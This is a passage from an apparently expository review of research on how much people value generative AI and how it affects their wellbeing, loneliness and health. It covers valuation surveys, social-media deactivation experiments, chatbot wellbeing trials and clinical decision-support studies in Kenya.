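How often people use AI predicts their valuations best. After accounting for other differences, the median for regular users is about $37 a month higher than for infrequent ones, and using AI at work adds about $9. Income had little connection with valuations in this survey once the researchers accounted for how people used AI. This is some evidence against the concern that a measure in dollars counts rich people's benefits more heavily, which could happen because a poor person may accept $20 for something that matters a great deal to her.

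### Imaginary money and keen respondents

Nobody in the Stanford survey received the money or had to stop using AI. People may demand more than they would if the offer were real, or may accept too readily because they won't actually have to give AI up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any such bias is probably present in every round of the survey, which makes changes in the valuations more informative than their levels. This reasonably defends the finding that valuations rose between 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't support the $172 billion estimate itself.

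The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and they may use AI more than other people do. The researchers point out that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from a separate source. This keeps the survey from overstating how many people use AI, but it could still overstate how heavily they use it. In the sample, 25.5% had a paid subscription. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% of Americans were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, which would be about one AI user in twenty. Employers' subscriptions explain some of the gap, because the survey counted them and consumers' card payments would mostly miss them. But if the sample also has too many heavy users, the mean is too high.

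Other choices lower the estimate. Respondents may have forgotten about AI inside search engines and other software, and they might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month. The broad conclusion that users gain more than companies earn is still fairly secure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on AI in 2025, and even the total with a $200 cap is six times that. Egan and colleagues also expect consumers to keep much of the surplus, because consumers are sensitive to price and increasingly see rival services as interchangeable.

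All of this concerns how much people value AI, which can differ from how much it benefits them. The woman from the earlier example, whose chatbot wrongly told her not to worry about her racing heart, might also want $100 to give it up, and that $100 would be added to the total benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise. Research on social media shows how much such omissions can matter.

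### People who wanted payment to leave Facebook

In autumn 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). The payments were real. If the researchers' offer was higher than the sum a participant named, she received the offer and had to deactivate her account. The offer did not depend on her answer, so she could not gain by exaggerating.

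The median amount users wanted for giving up the service for four weeks was $100, and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives a surplus of $31 billion for the four weeks.

The researchers then randomly chose some of the 61% of participants who had asked for less than $102 to be paid $102 to leave Facebook. More than 90% complied. Leaving freed an average of an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD compared with the control group, and about 80% of them said the break had been good for them. Weeks later they reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group did.

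So people demanded money to give up Facebook, even though giving it up made them slightly happier on average. This may be partly because they misjudged what life without Facebook would be like. If so, the amount they asked for should have fallen once they had tried it. It did fall, but only by up to 14%. After a month away, most participants still wanted substantial payments to stay away for another month.

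People also want things besides a good mood. Some participants missed family birthdays, online groups or the feeling of knowing what others were up to, and a person can reasonably accept a little more anxiety in exchange for these. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether wellbeing surveys or monetary valuations better represent people's interests, but their experiment shows that users can have a large positive WTA for a product that lowers their average wellbeing.

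The Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues also shows how easily valuations shift, even when the money is real. Before the break began, the researchers told one group that they would receive $102 for leaving, then asked what they would want for a second four weeks. Their valuations jumped, while the control group's did not. Some participants expected eight weeks to be harder than four, but the researchers think others had taken $102 as a guide to what leaving was worth. Answers also depend on whether a survey asks what people would pay to keep a service or what they would accept to give it up. Allcott and colleagues cite an online survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the median respondent would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but wanted $59 to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend asking what people would accept, on the grounds that AI users would be losing something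 they already have. A survey that asked what people would pay for AI might well produce a much smaller total.

A larger experiment before the 2020 American election confirmed that leaving improves mood a little (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week. Some left for six weeks, and a control group left for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

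Phone records from some participants showed that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using one app with using another, and its small effects don't show what would happen if people gave up social media altogether. Less than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

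### Paying for everyone to quit

Even a user who predicts her own happiness perfectly can demand money to give up a product she wishes did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, demonstrated this with over 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to value four weeks without the platform in three situations, again with real payments at stake:

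| Who leaves the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | want $55 | want $47 |
| The user, after other participating students have also been asked to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| The user and all other participating students at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A standard survey covers only the first situation, so we would conclude from it that TikTok benefits each user by $55. To see how the same students could also pay to be rid of it, suppose that a month in which nobody on campus has TikTok is worth $0 to a student. A month in which everyone has it, including her, is then worth −$24. She wants another $55 to give it up alone, so a month as the only one without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, but she would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market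 trap*.

Harm to people who are left out is central to this argument, and there is some direct evidence of it. A later account, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of students who did not use TikTok, and 56% of those who did not use Instagram, would pay something to have the platform deactivated across campus. Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they kept using it for fear of missing out.

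The size of the trap is less certain. About half of the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who stayed may have been unusually tired of social media. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of students signed up, and participants put the chance of that happening at about 45% for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less, so doubts about whether the deactivation would happen probably did not create the result. But only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60% would pay for everyone to leave it for four weeks, so some may have wanted a shared break more than a permanent end to the platform.

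### Is AI more like TikTok or a map?

As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps. Students still placed a clearly positive value on the apps when everyone would lose them together, and only 5% preferred a world without them. A navigation app helps people find their way whether or not their friends have one, and people without one don't feel left out.

Most uses of AI look closer to this. In the Stanford survey, 83% of users sought information with AI, 55% sought practical guidance and 54% sought help with writing, while only 22% used it for chatting, reflection or role play. A chatbot doesn't show users what their friends are doing, and its explanation of a tax form is just as useful if nobody they know uses AI. Egan and colleagues also found that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stayed with an AI provider for a year, a lower share than for many other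 subscriptions. This suggests that users aren't strongly tied to any one company, although many of those who left may have switched to a rival or a free version.

These are good reasons to expect WTA to be a better guide to benefit for AI than for TikTok, but they are weaker evidence that users notice every harm. Zhao and colleagues also studied people who mostly used AI for practical tasks and had agreed to stop for $40 a week. These people became less lonely when they stopped, though their mood did not change.

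AI can also create pressure to use it wherever people compete, even without a social feed. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their child's education. Parents gave a figure for each of several scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. They offered about $11 more (over 60%) when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. In a follow-up experiment, higher use by other teenagers did not make parents think that AI was better, which suggests that they were responding to pressure rather than treating wide use as a sign of quality.

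The researchers also told a random half of the parents in their first experiment about a trial in which students who had practised with AI later did nearly 20% worse without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, yet they offered as much for the subscription as the others did. However, 57% of them would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who had not heard about the trial. Individual valuations alone would not have shown this change of mind.

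The parents' study is weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok experiment, because no money depended on parents' answers about a world without AI for students. Fear of their children falling behind also explains only some of the parents' choices. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, 20% of those who supported a ban but let their children use AI mentioned this fear, while more than 70% said AI would help their children in the short run, even if it might harm them later.

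School is also an unusually competitive setting, since a better essay by one student can lower another's rank. Many jobs are partly competitive too, and nearly half of the Stanford respondents used AI for work. If two colleagues were competing for a promotion, each might want $100 to give up AI alone but only $10 if the other gave it up too. Adding up their separate answers would give a surplus of $200, although AI's existence would be worth only $20 to the pair. Neither figure includes what their employer and its customers might gain from better work.

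The Stanford survey can't show how common such cases are, because it only covers what each person would want for giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A second question could cover how much money they would want if everyone in their school or occupation lost AI for the same month. Someone who uses AI to plan meals should give nearly the same answer to both questions. A student applying to university might want money to give up AI alone, but be willing to pay for everyone to lose it.

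## Do people feel better with AI or without it?

Facebook users wanted to be paid to leave the platform even though it slightly lowered their wellbeing, so knowing how much money people want for giving up AI isn't enough to tell how it makes them feel. To find out, researchers ask people about their lives, ideally after randomly assigning who uses AI and how.

### How researchers measure feelings

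*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a large French trial, includes typical questions about well-being. Participants rate their *life satisfaction*, a judgement about their life as a whole, from 0 to 10 in a single question. They also answer *mood* questions about a short period, such as how happy and how depressed they felt yesterday.

*Loneliness* is often measured with a short form of a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It asks how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Each answer scores 1 for hardly ever or never, 2 for sometimes or 3 for often, so the total ranges from 3 to 9. The French researchers also ask how many dinners people ate alone in the past week, because how much time people spend alone doesn't always match how lonely they feel.

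Self-reports are imperfect because people use rating scales differently and forget how they felt days earlier. Random assignment deals with the first problem, since both groups should contain similar numbers of generous scorers, and daily questionnaires reduce the second. But participants usually know whether they are using AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and they may give the answers they think the researchers hope for.

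People may also misreport what they do. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, participants who had gone two weeks without AI later reported spending much less time on it than the control group did (a gap of 0.43 SD). About half of the participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference between the groups. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so they don't prove the reports wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with answers that nobody can check.

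### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Of the 625 who took part in mid-2026, 306 had to stop using AI assistants for 14 days, and the 319 in the control group had to stop for only one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. The control group's one-day break made it harder for people to guess what the researchers expected of them.

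Compared with the control group, people who stopped for two weeks changed as follows:

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
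| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |

Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly either. Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken it were 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives.

These results are surprising because 84% of participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help from other people, so someone who can't ask a chatbot for a recipe may call her mother. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of the comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would have sought from AI. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. If AI displaces human contact, the heaviest users should also benefit most from stopping,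 but they didn't. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

The estimate is imprecise. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the fall in loneliness, and 0.03 to 0.30 SD at follow-up, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. A small trial can detect a smaller effect by chance, but estimates that reach significance in this way tend to be too large.

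The trial was also too imprecise to rule out small effects on the outcomes that showed no clear change. At follow-up, mood was 0.08 SD better among people who had stopped, with a margin of error of about 0.14 SD. Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD in the 2018 experiment, and this trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the people assigned to the long break had left the study, compared with 26% of the control group. If the control participants who left were mostly busy people with many friends, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and the break would seem more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods to adjust for dropout, but these methods rely on the information they had about the people who left.

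Their main analysis also departed from the plan they registered in advance. They intended to compare the final survey with the first, but instead used all five surveys together. They disclose this and report that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size. The change is defensible because more surveys give a more precise answer, but registering a plan is meant to prevent researchers from choosing among analyses after seeing the data.

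The $40 condition also excluded people who would want more than $40 to give up AI, and they may be the people AI helps most.

### Advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has run two large trials. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

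Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. They were nearly as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. In the control group, 60% had followed a suggestion about their hobbies.

The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, depression, job satisfaction and mood. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, 6–8% of people gave answers that had crossed the usual threshold for possible depression or anxiety.

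People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to change her life may take advice and also feel better for other reasons.

In this trial, advice about problems did no more for wellbeing than a chat about gardening. Because everyone talked to GPT-4o, this doesn't show that either was useless. The trial also tested only a single conversation, with an extra filter that blocked harmful replies. A general wellbeing score can also miss the benefits of advice. If a model persuades someone to have a mole examined, the benefit may be large but not show up in her mood three weeks later.

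### Liking and wanting

The institute's other trial is about what happens when people use AI repeatedly. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. The payments people demand for giving up AI are closer to a measure of wanting.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by using a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. They also randomly assigned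 each person to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained some. People with a warm chatbot were also more attached to it. They were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points), and unlike the gap in engagement, this one widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

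Kirk and colleagues supplemented self-reports with a behavioral test. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye often. A goodbye may express politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

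For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues see as a possible sign of dependence. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about 25% of people would have shown the same pattern if both feelings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

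None of this led to better or worse psychological health. The difference between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 SD in emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small effects of warmth over four weeks, but not an effect that warm and cold chatbots share.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD), but this doesn't necessarily mean that emotional conversations did harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. This is only a hint that a month of talking to AI about public affairs may do some good, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and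 four-week groups.

### Apps and companions that helped

*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a trial of the Flourish app, provides the best evidence that an AI product can improve how people feel. The app's chatbot asks users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The trial enrolled 486 students at three American colleges in autumn 2024. Half received the app and instructions to use it at least twice a week, and the rest went on a waiting list.

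By week six, app users reported 0.33 SD more positive feelings, such as calm and energy, than the control group. Their sense of belonging grew. Loneliness fell in both groups, as one would expect while students settle into a new term, but it fell a little faster among app users. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The gap in positive feelings at week six is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other benefits are less certain, because they only just reached statistical significance and the trial tested at least twelve outcomes. After a standard correction for that many tests, the effects on loneliness and belonging would no longer be significant. The control group was also given nothing to do, so some of the benefit may have come simply from taking part in a wellbeing programme. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the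 company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it.

De Freitas also led the main experiments on AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. According to the abstract of the published version (2026), only talking to another person worked as well. Loneliness also fell in a study in which people used a companion for a week. *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*, an article from Knowledge at Wharton, describes the relief as lasting "at least for a short time". Another of the researchers works at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

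A smaller trial randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students to a programme of regular conversations with Replika, a companion app, or to a control group. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that the programme helped. The programme included academic help as well as emotional support, so companionship may not explain the whole effect.

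In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-term students sent daily texts to a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

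Comparing the chatbot with a journal is a more demanding test than comparing it with a waiting list, because journaling also gives people a daily task and a moment to reflect. But with only about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect differences of around 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for earlier loneliness. It may therefore have missed a modest advantage of the chatbot over the journal.

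### A month of personal conversations in France

The French trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects. It had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a *Fortune* article by Osmonbekov (2026). In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual.

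The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. People also ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant.

Fréget and colleagues did not favor this result in advance. Their plan gave equal weight to the possibilities that AI would help people work through their problems and that it would make them brood. The dinners are also useful evidence because they are easier to count than feelings, though people still had to remember and report them honestly.

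The plan allowed for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, so the harms could be real but small. The trial also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of being told to talk about personal matters every day. Writing about worries in a diary for a month might have led to the same brooding, but no group did that. Finally, the participants had these conversations because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a chatbot when they need one may use it at better moments.

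### Following people for a year

Trials rarely last longer than six weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from studies that survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to use or avoid AI. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. At any one time, between 26% and 30% of them were using chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice about their lives.

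Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more four months later. Low social connection, measured more broadly, also predicted more chatbot use. The results in the other direction depended on the measure. People who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later when asked a single question about emotional isolation, which would suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but chatbot use did not predict lower connection on the broader measure.

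Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, house moves and other major events. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that these events did not predict greater chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the pattern, though other hidden causes remain possible. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

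A Japanese study, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), reached a milder conclusion after following 3,533 adults for six months and separating seven uses of ChatGPT. At a single point in time, people who asked it questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower wellbeing. But these uses did not predict changes in wellbeing over the six months, which would fit with lonely people turning to ChatGPT and it having little effect on them. People who used it to organise data had higher wellbeing at a single point in time, while using it for programming was associated with falling wellbeing over time. With seven uses tested, a few such links could arise by chance.

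*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and continued use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower wellbeing. These links were very small. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

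Even this is hard to interpret, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Their wellbeing score also averages answers to six statements, three of which concern loneliness, belonging and support from others, so people who see others less will tend to score lower almost by definition.

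Also, 63% of the original users did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Product | Comparison | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All AI assistants, mainly ChatGPT | Two weeks without AI or one day | 2 weeks, then follow-up after 2 more | Less lonely without AI; no clear change in mood |
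| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | Advice on problems or a chat about hobbies | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Steered chatbot | Warm or cold version | 4 weeks | More attachment to warm version; same psychological health |
| Fréget and colleagues | AI tool of the user's choice | Daily personal conversations or usual habits | 4 weeks | Lonelier and less satisfied with daily conversations |
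| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Flourish | App or waiting list | 6 weeks | More positive feelings with the app; depression unchanged |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion chatbots | Other activities, including talking to a person | Up to a week | Less lonely after talking to a companion |
| UBC News | Supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student or keeping a journal | 2 weeks | Chatbot no better than the journal |
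| Folk and Dunn | Any chatbot used socially | Same people over time | 12 months | More use predicted more isolation on one measure of two |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage* | ChatGPT | Same people over time | 6 months | No lasting link between social uses and loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI | Same people over time | 12 months | Continued use went with slightly lower wellbeing |

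Timing explains much of the conflict between the companion experiments and the French trial. De Freitas and colleagues asked people soon after a conversation how lonely they felt, while Fréget and colleagues asked after a month, so both results can be true. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and there was no detectable effect on their psychological health.

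The comparison group matters as much. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers found no significant differences between ways of using ChatGPT, and Kirk and colleagues found no significant differences in health between people using warm and cold chatbots. Comparing one kind of daily conversation with another would not reveal whether every kind makes people slightly lonelier, so neither result contradicts the French finding. Flourish did better than a waiting list, and the Canadian chatbot did no better than a journal. Both would happen if a few minutes of daily reflection helped people and the AI added little.

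The products differ too. Flourish directs its users to activities, often with other people, and they used it for perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week. The French participants talked about themselves every day, mostly to general-purpose tools that weren't designed to encourage such activities. These differences could plausibly explain the opposite results on loneliness, but confirming that would require a trial that gave some people Flourish and others an ordinary chatbot.

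A companion reduced loneliness over one week in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but a chatbot built to be an ideal friend did not do so over two weeks in Canada. Differences in design don't obviously explain these conflicting results. There are also fewer independent teams than studies. De Freitas worked on both the companion experiments and the Flourish trial, which account for most of the positive results. Elizabeth Dunn worked on both the Canadian trial and the twelve-month survey, and several of the Stanford researchers behind the deactivation experiment also studied Character.AI users.

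The French trial found that personal conversations with AI don't relieve loneliness for the average adult. It deserves the most weight on this question because it was by far the largest and compared these conversations with ordinary life. Most of what people do with AI is practical, but the only evidence on practical uses comes from the deactivation experiment, and its result needs repeating with several thousand people.

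### National surveys

Governments and research institutes ask large samples of people how satisfied or lonely they are. At least one national survey now records whether people use AI for emotional support or company. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI this way always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. Such use was more common among people with several complaints, such as insomnia, back pain and depression (17%), than among people with none (6%).

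These figures closely resemble those in the invented survey above, in which AI had no effect on anyone's loneliness. A survey with new respondents each year can track how many lonely people turn to AI, but not whether it helps them. Long-running household panels, which follow the same people every year, would be more useful if they included a few questions about AI. Those questions would need to cover what people use AI for, since the Japanese study found different patterns for different uses. The panels would also need a count, such as dinners eaten alone, alongside the usual question about life satisfaction.

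Panels also include answers people gave before ChatGPT existed, which a new study can no longer collect from people who already use AI.

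## What can health data show?

Survey answers about mood and loneliness depend on what people can and will report. Health data also include events that somebody else can check, such as a diagnosis, a hospital admission or a death, but some studies of AI measure only the steps that come before those events. For example, a chatbot may correctly explain the symptoms of a woman whose heart races at night, she may then see a doctor, the doctor may avoid a mistake, and she may be spared a stroke. There is far more evidence about the early steps than about illness and death.

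### From correct answers to good decisions

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of how the public makes medical decisions with AI. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

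Without users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of scenarios and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well on both measures.

Bean and colleagues found that much of the models' knowledge did not reach users in conversation. Users often didn't know which details to give, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and users struggled to tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones.

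All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. But more medical knowledge would hardly have helped people name the condition, because the models on their own already identified it about 95% of the time. A model that asks better questions might help, but testing that would take another trial with human users. Knowing what to do next also matters more for health than knowing the condition's name. The man with the headache may need an ambulance whether or not he has heard of a brain haemorrhage, and the models were weak at judging the next step even without users involved.

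Nobody in the trial was ill. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, doubts that people pretending to be patients behave like real ones, who care more about the answer and already have ideas about what is wrong. Real patients might do better with a chatbot because they can describe symptoms that a written scenario leaves out, or they might do worse if they are frightened.

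Reiter found one trial with real patients, in which 100 people used an experimental Google chatbot a few days before a doctor's appointment. Doctors watched the sessions and never had to stop one, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. This is somewhat reassuring, but even if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 sessions (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

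Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what people would do without it. According to OpenAI figures cited by Medical Economics, 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and about seven in ten of these conversations happen outside clinic hours. At those hours, the realistic alternative is often a web search, as in the Oxford trial. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of seeing an available doctor gives up more than someone who would otherwise have searched the web.

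### AI support in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians use AI too, and researchers can ask patients whether they recovered. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool, based on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects. The officer can ignore the signal.

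In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom of Penda Health and colleagues studied 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports showed no clear difference in recovery, with about 4% in each group saying they felt no better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with patients' health as its main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Family doctors decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment counted as failed if, for example, the patient had to return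 with the same symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to 1 caused.

The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, so if its patients were unusually ill, AI would look worse without the adjustment. Still, the estimate is weak evidence of a benefit, because it changes direction after adjustment and its range includes zero.

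The clinics' records improved more clearly. When officers had AI, the odds of a high rating from reviewers were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. However, reviewers judged quality from the officers' notes, and an officer could copy the AI's suggestions into those notes without treating the patient differently. The higher ratings may therefore not reflect better care, especially since the trial found no clear change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, misused malaria drugs or diagnosed high blood pressure. The error rates in the earlier study are open to the same doubt, since reviewers judged those from records as well.

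Officers also often don't fully follow good advice, which limits how much it can improve patients' health. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Serious events were even rarer. About 3.5 patients per 1,000 died or went into hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. If AI prevented a quarter of these events, a trial would need about 125,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more after accounting for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Two outside academics likewise estimated that detecting modest differences in such events could take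 more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

AI Consult may have saved a little money. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, and running the model cost $0.04. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

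Two weeks is also too short to reveal whether clinicians who rely on AI lose skills, as a study of colonoscopy suggests they might.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

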